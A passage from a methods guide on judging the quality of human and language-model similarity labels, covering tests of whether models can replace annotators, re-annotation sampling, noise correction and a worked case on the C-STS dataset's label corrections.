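| Left-out rating | Remaining ratings | Human's distance | Model's distance | Result |
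|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Model closer |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 2.55 | 0.71 | Model closer |

The model does well here because its rating is in the middle. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gave the mean of the humans' ratings would be at least as close as every left-out human on every item. A middle rating suits a benchmark that publishes only averages, but a model can pass without being able to tell which pairs people disagree about.

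The allowance, ε, makes the test easier to pass than its name suggests. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that an expert is closer than the model on 60 of 200 pairs, the model is closer on 40, and they tie on 100. Then ρ_h is 0.80 and ρ_f is 0.70, so the expert does better. But the gap of 0.10 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.20 (*t* = −2.0), so the model counts as beating this expert. With the same numbers for three experts, the model passes even after the correction for multiple tests.

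Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. In the dataset closest to word similarity, crowd workers chose which of 16 relations holds between two associated words. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each beat half of the eight workers, just enough to pass, although they matched the majority label on only 38% and 39% of the items. The standard was low because the workers agreed on only about a third of the items.

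Giving the models four labelled examples usually improved their results, but asking them to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases. The contrast with Xiao and colleagues' results may be due to the newer model or the task. Either way, a benchmark creator can't assume that asking for reasons will help.

Passing the test justifies using the same model and prompt in place of one more annotator of the same kind, on further items of the same kind. It doesn't justify replacing a whole panel, because the model only has to match individual annotators, whose ratings are much noisier than the panel's average. A pass also doesn't carry over to other judgments about the same texts. When rating summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

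The test also can't establish validity. If all the annotators rate relatedness when they should be rating similarity, as many did for WordSim-353, a model that makes the same mistake will pass and one that follows the intended definition may fail. A failure doesn't prove that the model is worse than people either, because when the humans disagree a lot, it is hard to show statistically that anyone is closer to the rest.

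### How many people a model is worth

Published similarity labels usually average several ratings, so it is more useful to ask how many human raters would together achieve the same score as the model. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) calls this number rater equivalence.

In a second study, *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) estimated how many people it takes to match GPT-4's ratings in quality on four datasets. One contains 672 pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". New participants rated how related the word's two meanings were, from 1 to 5. Trott averaged the ratings of groups of different sizes, starting with one person, and found the smallest group whose average matched the published scores as well as GPT-4 did. That group had more than one person for every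 dataset, but only two for some. Combining GPT-4's ratings with people's worked better than using either alone, which suggests that their errors were partly different.

Rater equivalence can also be estimated roughly without new ratings. If the model's correlation with the shared values is *m*, the model is equivalent to the number of people whose mean rating would have a reliability of *m*² under the Spearman-Brown formula. For SimLex-999, *m* was 0.86 and the published correlation between two raters was 0.67, so GPT-4 was equivalent to 1.4 raters. Using the 0.78 correlation between one rater and the mean of the rest instead gives about 1.8. The mean of five such raters would have a correlation of about 0.94 with the shared values, well above GPT-4's. If the correlation between two raters were only 0.3, a model with the same *m* would be equivalent to 6.6 raters. A high rater equivalence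 may therefore mean that the model is good or that the people disagree a lot.

Comparing a language model with individual people can be misleading, as evidence from other tasks shows. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings were closer to the group mean than those of 29 of 36 people. But averaging more people raised the correlation with the group mean substantially, while averaging several models raised it only modestly. The paper suggests language models may be less independent of one another than people are.

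How well a model can stand in for human annotators also depends on the task and on which people it is compared with. *HUME* (2025) compared nine models with human annotators on tasks commonly used to test text embeddings. GPT-5 was almost as accurate as people at classification (78.9% against 79.1%), but at reranking even the best model, Mistral Small, scored 78.0% against 88.3% for people. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* warns that rater equivalence measured against one group of people may not hold for another. With similarity labels, for example, the second group might give more weight to shared categories.

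### Models, crowd workers and human coders

Whether a model should replace human annotators also depends on who those annotators would be. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three coders, who were the authors themselves, all PhD students trained in political science. The tasks came from 14 political science papers and involved general text coding, such as deciding whether a text was about gun control, rather than judging similarity.

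For each paper, the crowd workers labelled the ten texts on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The average alpha over the 14 papers was 0.329 between a language model and a human coder and 0.199 between a crowd worker and a human coder. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 0.03 to 0.23. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the papers.

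These alphas are low partly because half of the texts were chosen for being difficult. In a larger comparison, with 100 randomly chosen texts per paper, alpha between the human coders averaged 0.61 in the seven papers where they agreed more and 0.28 in the other seven. All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with the coders to a similar degree, with alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 to 0.44 in the second.

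The instructions may have favoured the models, because Nakamura and colleagues based their codebook template on research on prompting language models and filled in the details with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. Crowd workers might have done better with instructions written for them. The human coders also had no training or practice round, and a trained team would probably have agreed more. For three papers whose detailed original codebooks were available, the results were much the same for models and human coders.

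In one task, the wording of the instructions affected agreement more than the choice between crowd workers and models did on average. After Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions and the rules for mixed cases, alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 or more with the coders. Alpha among the crowd workers rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. Similarity guidelines often don't specify how to weight different aspects, so clarifying them may also improve agreement more than changing the annotators would.

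### Testing models on labels made by models

High agreement with people is less reassuring when the labels are used to test other language models. Models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes, so a benchmark labelled by one model may mark another model's wrong answers as correct.

Suppose that model A's labels and model B's predictions each have a correlation of 0.85 with the true similarities. If their mistakes are unrelated, B's expected score on a benchmark labelled by A is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. But if the correlation between A and B is also 0.85, as it roughly is for Xiao and colleagues' models, B scores 0.85. Now suppose that model C's predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the true similarities and that its mistakes are unrelated to A's. C's expected score is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81, so the benchmark ranks C below B even though C is much more accurate.

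The same problem can arise when a language model only checks labels or selects items. Researchers have used models to correct C-STS, for instance, and to filter the story triples. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested the effect on grammar benchmarks. Each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable. A model gets the item right if it gives the supposedly acceptable sentence the higher probability.

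Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs with about 20 human judgments each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. Three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, checked the labels by either choosing the better sentence of each pair or rating every sentence separately from 1 to 5.

When the models chose between the English sentences, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). Someone who approved every label without reading the sentences would agree about 94.5% of the time, because the benchmark's label lacked majority support on only 19 pairs (5.5%). The models found 9% to 20% of these unsupported labels, while a single person found 47%. When the models rated the sentences instead, they found more unsupported labels but also flagged many good pairs. On a measure that combines missed labels and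 wrongly flagged pairs, no model did better than one person on either dataset, although 19 unsupported labels are too few for a precise estimate.

Tang and Qu then tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the pairs whose labels most people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs flagged by the main filter, Gemini's ratings, than on those it accepted. In one French pair, 92% of the human judges preferred a sentence that refers to a painter's "matériaux" over one with "médiums". All the checking methods flagged this pair, and only two of the ten models agreed with the human majority. Deleting all the flagged pairs would raise the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. A repeat in Dutch, with the methods fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points and an extra gain of 1.6 points.

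Part of the gap exists because some pairs are hard. The open models scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that one person flagged but most other people supported than on the rest. For pairs flagged by a majority of three people, the difference was 21.7 points, about the same as for Gemini's ratings. Human filtering therefore also raises scores. On the French data, every open model scored higher after Gemini's filtering than after human filtering, by 3.4 points on average, but on the English and Dutch data the averages were almost identical.

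The filter also barely affected the ranking of the open models, with at most two of the 45 pairs of models changing places. Researchers could therefore use it to rank these models with little loss of accuracy, but it would overstate how closely the models match human judgment. Larger models might behave differently, since none of the models tested had more than 9 billion parameters. Tang and Qu recommend that people review the pairs a model flags instead of deleting them automatically, because many are valid and hard.

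Xiao and colleagues used their 71,346 model-labelled pairs to train a smaller program that scores the similarity of word pairs. On pairs held back from training, the program's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.905 with the language models' labels. On the 659 human-rated pairs, its correlation with the human scores was 0.667. The language models' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.892 with the human scores on the same pairs, so the drop probably comes mainly from differences between the human-rated pairs and the training pairs, rather than from poor labels. A test set that the language models had drawn up and labelled in the same way as the training data would not have revealed this drop.

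## How re-annotating a sample tests a corpus

A researcher who wants to use an existing corpus can check its labels by having new people relabel some of the items. This costs much less than relabelling everything, and it can show how many labels are wrong and whether the labels measure what the researcher needs.

1. State the intended use. "Testing whether a model can tell paraphrases from related phrases" is specific enough to settle what counts as a wrong label.
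2. Draw a random sample of the items, or a random sample from each of several groups (a stratified sample).
3. Hide the old labels from the new annotators.
4. Choose the annotators and how many will label each item. Estimating the reliability of their labels takes at least two per item.
5. Fix the guidelines and the rule for settling disagreements before anyone starts.
6. Compare the new labels with the old ones.
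7. Inspect the items on which they differ.
8. Decide whether to keep the corpus, repair it, restrict it to certain uses or drop it.

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, followed several of these steps when they checked a benchmark that labels words with their dictionary sense in a given sentence. Three lexicographers chose senses without seeing the old label or one another's choices. The researchers had decided beforehand that a sense would become the new label if at least two lexicographers chose it. But the screen highlighted senses identified as plausible in the earlier annotation or by automatic systems. The researchers told the lexicographers not to treat the highlights as hints, but they acknowledge that the highlighting may still have influenced the choices.

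Model predictions can influence annotators too. The annotators who corrected two sets of logic translations for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) couldn't see the outputs of the models under test, so those outputs couldn't bias them towards one model's way of reasoning.

A quicker method is to show annotators the old label and ask whether it is right. This may work for clear categories, but an annotator who sees that a sentence pair has a score of 3.2 will probably accept that score unless it is far off.

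### Random samples and suspicious items

Philippov and colleagues used several models to look for doubtful labels among 4,917 items, and the lexicographers reviewed the 363 flagged items rather than a random sample. They changed 211 labels, 58% of those flagged, and removed another 56 items. The 58% is a poor estimate of the whole benchmark's error rate, because the models picked items that were likely to be wrong. If the changes are correct, at least 4.3% of all the labels were wrong. There is no useful upper limit, since nobody reviewed the other 4,554 items.

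Philippov and colleagues therefore don't report an error rate for the benchmark. They also point out that a label could change only if models' answers differed from it, so every correction moved the label towards a sense that at least one model had chosen. Searching for suspicious items is an efficient way to repair a corpus. For estimating an error rate, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends random sampling.

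A stratified sample can combine the two. If the lexicographers also reviewed 100 random items from the 4,554 unflagged ones and found two wrong labels, that rate would imply about 91 wrong labels among the unflagged items. The estimated error rate for the whole benchmark would then be (211 + 91)/4,917, or 6.1%. The 95% interval would be wide, from about 4.5% to 10.8%, because they had checked only 100 unflagged items.

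Klie and colleagues recommend the exact confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson described in 1934. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the lower limit is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain 20 or more wrong labels only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would contain 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The table assumes that the corpus is much larger than the sample.

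| Labels checked | Wrong labels | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10% to 34% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |

A sample of 100 can show that a corpus has a serious problem, but not how serious it is. Even if none of the 100 labels is wrong, the corpus could have an error rate of up to 3.6%.

When a researcher only needs to know whether the labels are good enough, Klie and colleagues borrow acceptance sampling from manufacturing. In its sequential form, an inspector checks one item at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. Klie and colleagues tried this on CoNLL-2003, a corpus of news text with names marked, where 6.4% of the sentences contain a known error. With a plan meant to accept error rates up to 2% and reject those of 5% or more, the inspector stopped after about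 98 sentences on average. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points would have taken 288 sentences if the expected rate was 2%, and 443 if it was 5%.

These calculations are valid only if the items are independent. Similarity corpora often use the same sentence in several pairs, so one misunderstood sentence can produce several wrong labels. A sample of 100 pairs built from 30 sentences contains less information than the 100 independent pairs assumed in the table. Drawing sentences at random and then taking one pair for each would avoid this.

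The interval also accounts only for sampling error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares a sampled estimate with a full review of the same corpus, a collection of scanned documents sorted into 16 types. The sample, with 1,000 documents of each type, gave an error rate of 8.1%, plus or minus about 0.4 points. The full review of the training documents found 8.97%. The sample review may have missed errors that people notice only after seeing many similar documents. In a similarity corpus, an annotator who ignored negation would be hard to spot from a few scattered pairs.

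### Mistakes by the new annotators

A difference between an old label and a new one may be the new annotator's mistake. Suppose that the new annotators reject a share *s* of the wrong labels and a share *f* of the correct ones. If the true error rate is *π*, the share of labels they reject is

$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If annotators reject 20% of the labels in a sample, and they reject 90% of wrong labels (*s* = 0.90) and 5% of correct ones (*f* = 0.05), the estimated error rate is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If *f* is 0.10, the estimate falls to 12.5%. The correction matters most for a corpus with few wrong labels, because annotators with an *f* of 0.05 would reject 5% of the labels even if none were wrong.

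*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, measures its annotator's error rates on control images with known answers. The annotator could answer "unclear", so the audit reports each error rate as a range, counting these answers first as correct and then as wrong. If 20 of 100 labels were wrong and 10 were unclear, the range would be 20% to 30%.

Control items are harder to find for similarity. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, note that WordSim-353 has no true value for any pair except "tiger" and "tiger". Annotators' error rates on such obvious pairs would greatly underestimate their error rates on pairs in the middle of the scale.

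On a graded scale, it is also unclear how far apart two labels must be before one of them is wrong. Suppose individual ratings vary around a shared value with a standard deviation of one point. If the old label is a single rating and the new one is the mean of five, their difference has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/5) = 1.10. The old and new labels would then differ by more than a point for about 36% of the pairs, even though everyone rated the same thing with ordinary care. For graded labels, the correlation between old and new labels is usually more informative than an error rate.

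### Original or revised guidelines

Re-annotation under the original guidelines tests whether the labels can be reproduced. Welty and colleagues did this with WordSim-353, collecting 13 new ratings of each pair from a group of 50 crowd workers. The old and new averages had a rank correlation of 0.87. The score for "situation" and "conclusion" went from 4.81 to 4.80, while the score for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19.

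This test can't show that the labels are valid. New raters who follow WordSim-353's instructions will probably mix similarity with relatedness too.

Re-annotating a sample under revised guidelines tests whether the corpus's labels suit a particular purpose. The new guidelines define what the researcher wants to measure, such as whether one phrase could replace the other. Welty and colleagues say that changing the guidelines creates "a new instrument", which measures something different. When the new labels differ from the old ones, the original annotators may still have followed their instructions correctly.

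It is best to run both tests on the same sample, since together they point to different decisions.

| Finding | Sensible decision |
|---|---|
| Both sets of guidelines give labels close to the old ones | Keep the corpus |
| Only the original guidelines do | Restrict the corpus to what those guidelines measure |
| Most labels hold up, and the errors are in a recognisable group of items | Repair that group |
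| Neither set of guidelines gives labels close to the old ones | Relabel the corpus or drop it |

The third decision depends on inspecting the differences. If most of the wrong labels are on pairs that contain numbers, somebody can relabel all such pairs in the corpus.

### Separating noise from a difference in meaning

"Close" can't mean identical, because noise alone makes two sets of labels differ. The attenuation formula, which gives the effect of noise on a model's score, also applies to two sets of labels. Solved for the correlation without noise, it is

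$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{old}}\,R_{\text{new}}}}$$

Suppose one annotator labelled each item in a corpus, and these labels have a reliability of 0.50. A new panel, working under revised guidelines, produces labels with a reliability of 0.85, which takes six annotators if the labels of any two correlate at 0.5. The old and new labels correlate at 0.50.

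If both sets measured the same thing, the expected correlation would be √(0.50 × 0.85) = 0.65. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.50 by 0.65 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.77. Noise explains part of the poor match, but the two sets also seem to measure somewhat different things.

That conclusion depends heavily on the reliability of the old labels.

| Reliability of the old labels | Corrected correlation |
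|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 |

In the first row, noise accounts for the whole difference. The old labels measure the right thing, but imprecisely, so more annotators would fix them. In the last row, the old labels precisely measure something else, so more annotators working under the same guidelines wouldn't help.

One label per item isn't enough to tell which row applies, because it gives only the sum of *V* (real differences between items) and *D* (the annotators' departures). A variance of 2 could be 1.8 from the items and 0.2 from the annotators, or the reverse. Separating them requires second labels from comparable annotators on some of the items.

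If the original annotators are no longer available, a researcher can estimate the reliability of their labels by having a new panel label the sample under the original guidelines. Suppose the panel's labels have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate with the old single-annotator labels at 0.65. If both sets measure the same thing, the old labels have a reliability of 0.65²/0.85, or about 0.50. The researcher can then correct for this unreliability when comparing the old labels with those of a second panel that follows revised guidelines. The calculation assumes that the old and new annotators understood the original guidelines alike, so the first panel can't also test whether they did.

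The corrected value also has a wide margin of error. With 100 items, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.63. Dividing by 0.65 gives 0.52 to 0.97, a range consistent with either a large difference in meaning or almost none. With 400 items, the corrected interval is about 0.65 to 0.87. Uncertainty about the reliabilities would widen both intervals.

For WordSim-353, *Collect, Measure, Repeat* reports a correlation of 0.87 between the original average ratings and those from the first new round, and of 0.95 between the two new rounds. With 13 ratings per pair, the averages in each round have a reliability of roughly 0.93 to 0.95. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlations to about 0.92 and 1.01.

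Corrected values can exceed 1 because the correlation and the reliabilities are estimates. The two recent rounds agree about as well as is possible given their noise, while the original ratings differ from them slightly more than noise would explain. That fits the changes in familiar names over almost 20 years, though the raters also came from a different population.

The formula must use the reliabilities of the labels being compared. These labels are averages, so using the single-rating reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.57 from Wong and Paritosh would turn the 0.87 into an impossible 1.50.

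Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, adapted the correction to categorical labels. They measure chance-corrected agreement between people in different groups and divide it by the square root of the product of the agreement within each group. Their data are judgments of which emotions people's faces express in short videos. For "awe", agreement between raters in Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12, so the corrected value is 0.69. For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur but about zero between them, so the two groups evidently had different ideas of what contentment looks like.

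Wong and colleagues suggest checking a crowdsourced dataset with this method by having trusted annotators relabel a random subset. A high corrected value would mean that the crowd and the trusted annotators make similar judgments, but it wouldn't rule out a misunderstanding that both groups share.

### Re-annotating phrase pairs for paraphrase

In *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back*, Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015) used re-annotation to test whether an existing corpus suited a new purpose, measuring how well models recognise paraphrases of short phrases. The corpus, by Mitchell and Lapata (2010), had 324 pairs of two-word phrases, which volunteers had rated for similarity from 1 to 7.

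Wieting and colleagues found that the highest-rated noun-noun pair was "television set" and "television programme". Among adjective-noun pairs, "older man" and "elderly woman" ranked near the top. The phrases in each pair are closely related, but neither could replace the other in a sentence.

Two of the authors, both native English speakers, then relabelled the pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. A 5 meant the phrases were equivalent in many contexts, a 3 that they were roughly equivalent in a few, and a 1 that they were never equivalent. Afterwards the researchers merged 1 with 2 and 4 with 5.

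| Phrase type | Correlation between the two authors | Kappa between the two authors | Correlation of new labels with old | One original rater against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective-noun | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Noun-noun | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Verb-noun | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

On noun-noun pairs, the new labels matched the old ones less well (0.38) than one original rater matched the others (0.49). Wieting and colleagues conclude that the original noun-noun ratings in particular had favoured association over paraphrase. They released the new labels as a separate dataset, ML-Paraphrase, and the original ratings remain available for measuring a broader kind of similarity.

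Some of the gap between the phrase types is noise, since the two authors also agreed least on noun-noun pairs. The figures in the table allow a rough correction. They imply a reliability of about 0.3 for a single original rating and almost 0.9 for the average of the 18 or so ratings that each pair received. The description of the comparison doesn't make clear whether it used individual ratings or averages, so the table gives results for both.

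| Phrase type | Corrected, if the old labels were averages | Corrected, if they were individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective-noun | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| Noun-noun | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Verb-noun | 0.63 | 1.03 |

Noun-noun pairs have the lowest value in both columns, which supports the conclusion. But the first column suggests that the old labels suit paraphrase badly for every phrase type, while the second suggests a problem only with noun-noun pairs. The difference between 0.38 and 0.56 could also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.7 standard errors with 108 pairs of each type.

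The original guidelines are not an obvious cause of the problem, since Mitchell and Lapata told raters to "Rate the similarity of the phrases not their association" and gave "increasing taxation" and "public protest" as a pair that deserves a low rating. The raters may not have followed this instruction. Or the corpus may have contained few noun-noun paraphrases, so that pairs with a partial overlap in meaning received the highest ratings. Even the noun-noun pairs that Mitchell and Lapata had selected as highly similar averaged only 4.13 out of 7.

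The new labels may also have problems. Only two people assigned them, and both had a stake in the result because they were developing paraphrase models to test on the labels. They had also helped decide what should count as a paraphrase, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared view. Wieting and colleagues had first tried crowd workers, who they say performed poorly because the phrases were so short and few of the pairs were paraphrases. If they judged the workers by their own idea of a paraphrase, some of the supposed mistakes may have been differences of opinion. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* similarly acknowledges that its corrections may contain mistakes and that other criteria for ambiguity could be equally defensible.

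The annotators, their number and the guidelines all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference. Four outsiders could help settle this for the noun-noun pairs if two annotated them with the original guidelines and two with the paraphrase guidelines. This would take only 432 judgments.

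## A worked case: the conditional similarity dataset and its corrections

Two research teams have re-annotated parts of C-STS, a dataset in which people rate how similar two sentences are under a stated condition. One team's new labels differed from the old ones on 55% of the items. The other team inspected a sample of the old labels and judged 23% of them inaccurate. The figures differ largely because the teams counted different things as mistakes.

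One sentence in a pair from the dataset describes a female tennis player jumping and swinging her racket in front of an audience, and the other describes a young lady playing tennis while a ball girl retrieves a ball behind her. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pair has a label of 5 under the condition "The sport being played" and 1 under the condition "The number of people".

### How the creators built the dataset

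*C-STS* takes its sentences from the captions of about 114,000 photographs. It uses an image model to find similar photographs, pairs their captions, and drops pairs that share too many words or have too little in common. The remaining pairs mostly describe comparable scenes in different words.

Crowd workers wrote the conditions and rated the sentence pairs. A qualifying test on both tasks left a pool of 271 workers. For each pair, a worker wrote one condition under which the sentences are similar and one under which they are not. Other workers then rated the pair under each condition and could tick a box if the condition didn't apply to both sentences. Quality checks reduced the 20,000 collected items to 18,908, which were split into 11,342 for training, 2,834 for validation and 4,732 for testing.

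The creators don't say how many people rated each item. The labels are whole numbers, which could come from a single rating, a majority vote or a rounded average. They report agreement only for a random sample of 100 items with three independent ratings each, where Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.61. The labels are spread fairly evenly over the five points, so two annotators would agree by chance about 20% of the time. A kappa of 0.61 therefore means that two annotators agreed on about 69% of the items (0.20 + 0.61 × 0.80).

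The conditions are less varied than the creators wanted. In their guidelines, they asked for abstract conditions such as "The sentiment of the people" and described "The number of people" as valid but less preferred. "The number of people" still became the most common condition, with 520 training items, and about one in six training items has a condition about a number of some kind.

Such repetition makes it easier to guess a label without reading the sentences. When the creators trained a model on the conditions alone, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with the labels, compared with 0.40 for the same model trained on complete items. Presumably the model learned which conditions usually have low or high labels.

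### Relabelling the validation items

In a pilot for *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 150 training items under the dataset's public guidelines, choosing the items according to how often each kind of condition occurs. The new labels matched the old ones exactly on 40% of the items, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets was 0.504.

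A 40% match is far below the 69% implied by the creators' kappa of 0.61. With chance agreement of 20%, it corresponds to a kappa of 0.25. The pilot may have had more difficult conditions than the creators' sample, and the new annotators hadn't taken the workers' qualifying test. The people who rated the 100 sample items may also have worked more carefully than those who produced the rest of the labels. Whatever the reason, 0.61 seems too high for the labels that the creators released.

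Tu and colleagues identified four causes of disagreement and gave an example of each.

| Cause | Sentences (shortened) | Condition | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no condition on a five-point scale | A tennis player stands on one foot after returning the ball. A tennis player gets ready to hit the ball at a match. | number of people | 3 | 5 |
| Ambiguous condition | An oak table stands in a dining room. Three couches surround a coffee table in a living room. | the table | 1 | 3 |
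| Unclear how much to infer | A toilet in a stall has a sink attached. A bathroom has a toilet, a sink and a garbage can. | room type | 2 | 4 |
| Invalid condition | A cat hisses as it tries to fit into a bowl. A black cat sits down. | color of animal | 2 | None |

Two numbers are either equal or not, so it's unclear when a number condition should get a 2 or a 4. The examples in the rating guidelines gave a 5 to three boys and three girls, and a 3 to two crowds of unknown size, but none compared two different numbers. Workers used their own judgment for such pairs. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* lists several contradictory labels from the training set. A pair of sentences about two people in a restaurant booth and three at a table got a 4 for number of people, while a pair about one diver and two males on a rock got a 1. Another pair, in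 which both sentences described one child, got a 4 instead of a 5.

The new label for the tennis example is open to question. Each sentence mentions one player, which supports a 5. But a tennis match needs at least two players, so a rater could reasonably consider the number unclear and choose 3, the score the guidelines gave for crowds.

In the second example, "the table" doesn't specify which property of the tables to compare. A rater who compares their type may give a different answer from one who compares their shape or size. In the third, the first sentence never mentions a bathroom, but a toilet and a sink make one very likely. Raters who accept this inference will give a high rating, and raters who consider only what is stated will give a lower one. In the last example, the first sentence doesn't give the cat's colour. The workers had a box for such cases, but the item still received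 a 2.

Four researchers and graduate students in linguistics and computer science then relabelled the 2,834 validation items, with an added rule for each cause:

- Yes-or-no conditions get a 5 for equal, a 1 for unequal or a 3 for possibly equal, and never a 2 or a 4.
- A condition that names no property, such as "the table", refers to the type of thing.
- Annotators may infer only what a sentence directly implies with high confidence. A snowy hill, for instance, indicates the weather.
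- Items with invalid conditions get no rating.

The annotators marked 214 items (7.6%) as invalid, which left 2,620. Tu and colleagues report that the new labels differed from the old ones on 55% of the items. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.492, almost the same as in the pilot.

Tu and colleagues give no figure for agreement among the four annotators and don't say whether any two of them labelled the same items. They acknowledge that the new labels may still contain unintentional errors and subjective judgments.

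### How many of the old labels were wrong

The 55% that Tu and colleagues call an "apparent annotation error rate" is how often the new label differs from the original. A change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. Some differences follow automatically from the new rules. Suppose a worker compared two people with three and chose 2 because the numbers differ but are close. The rating guidelines did not rule out a 2, but under the new rules the new label could not match it.

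However, the new rules can't be the main explanation, because the labels differed even more often in the pilot, which didn't use them (60% of items). The pilot items came from another part of the dataset and over-represented some conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how many differences the rules added or removed.

An error rate of 55% also assumes that every new label is right. Suppose instead that the old and new labels are equally accurate, each being right with probability *p*, and that wrong labels fall evenly on the other four points of the scale. Two labels then match if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

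$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{4} = 0.45$$

This gives *p* = 0.65, so 35% of the old labels would be wrong, along with 35% of the new ones.

A language model's ratings offer some evidence about which set is better. The creators of *C-STS* found that GPT-4's ratings, made without any examples, had a correlation of 0.395 with the old validation labels. Tu and colleagues used a similar prompt with a later version of GPT-4 and found a correlation of 0.642 with the new labels on 30% of the relabelled items. If both sets of labels measure the same thing, and if GPT-4 and the two groups of annotators make unrelated mistakes, the attenuation formula gives three equations with three unknowns. Solving them gives the reliability of each set:

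$$R_{\text{old}} = \frac{0.395 \times 0.492}{0.642} = 0.30, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.642 \times 0.492}{0.395} = 0.80$$

These assumptions probably favour the new labels. GPT-4 may treat two people and three people as simply different, as the new rules do, and its errors would then be related to the new annotators' errors. The new set also leaves out the invalid items, on which any rating is a guess. But the difference in reliability is large, and every model that Tu and colleagues compared on both sets, except GPT-3.5, scored at least 40% higher with the new labels.

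The lower estimate of 23% comes from a different method, manual inspection. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* examined 300 items and judged the original rating inaccurate on 69 of them. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 28%. Roughly a third of the inaccurate ratings were serious errors, such as a high rating for clearly dissimilar sentences.

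Elsewhere the paper gives an example of an error in which the label is hard to defend. A little girl brushes her teeth in one sentence and a woman brushes hers in the other, yet the label for "Gender of person" is 1.

| What the researchers counted | Items | Share of old labels |
|---|---|---|
| New label not identical, public guidelines | 150 | 60% |
| New label not identical, added rules | 2,834, of which 214 invalid | 55% |
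| Old label inaccurate on inspection | 300 | 23% |
| Old label seriously wrong on inspection | 300 | About 8% |

The 55% and the 23% are compatible. An annotator who would choose 5 when labeling independently, and so create a difference, may still accept a 4 as reasonable when inspecting it. The 23% is therefore closer to the share of labels that a competent annotator would reject, although it may be too low, since people tend to accept a rating they are shown. The researchers also had a stake in the check, because they were using the same 300 items to validate their own corrections.

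### The automatic error finder

Tu and colleagues also built a program to look for doubtful labels in the rest of the dataset. It works in five steps.

1. Turn the condition into a question, such as "What is the number of people?", and have GPT-3.5 answer it for each sentence in a word or short phrase.
2. Sort the pairs of answers into groups by topic, such as numbers, colours or food.
3. Within each group, rank the pairs by how similar the two answers are, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).
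4. Convert the ranks into labels from 1 to 5, giving each label a fixed share of the pairs.
5. Flag every item whose old label differs from the label obtained this way.

They used half of the relabelled validation items to set up the groups and the shares, and tested the program on the other half. With its best settings, the program reached an F1 of 0.824 when every changed label was counted as an error.

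F1 can be high even for a useless method if errors are common. Flagging every item would catch every changed label (a recall of 1), but only 55% of the flagged items would have one (a precision of 0.55), so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.55 \times 1}{0.55 + 1} = 0.71$$

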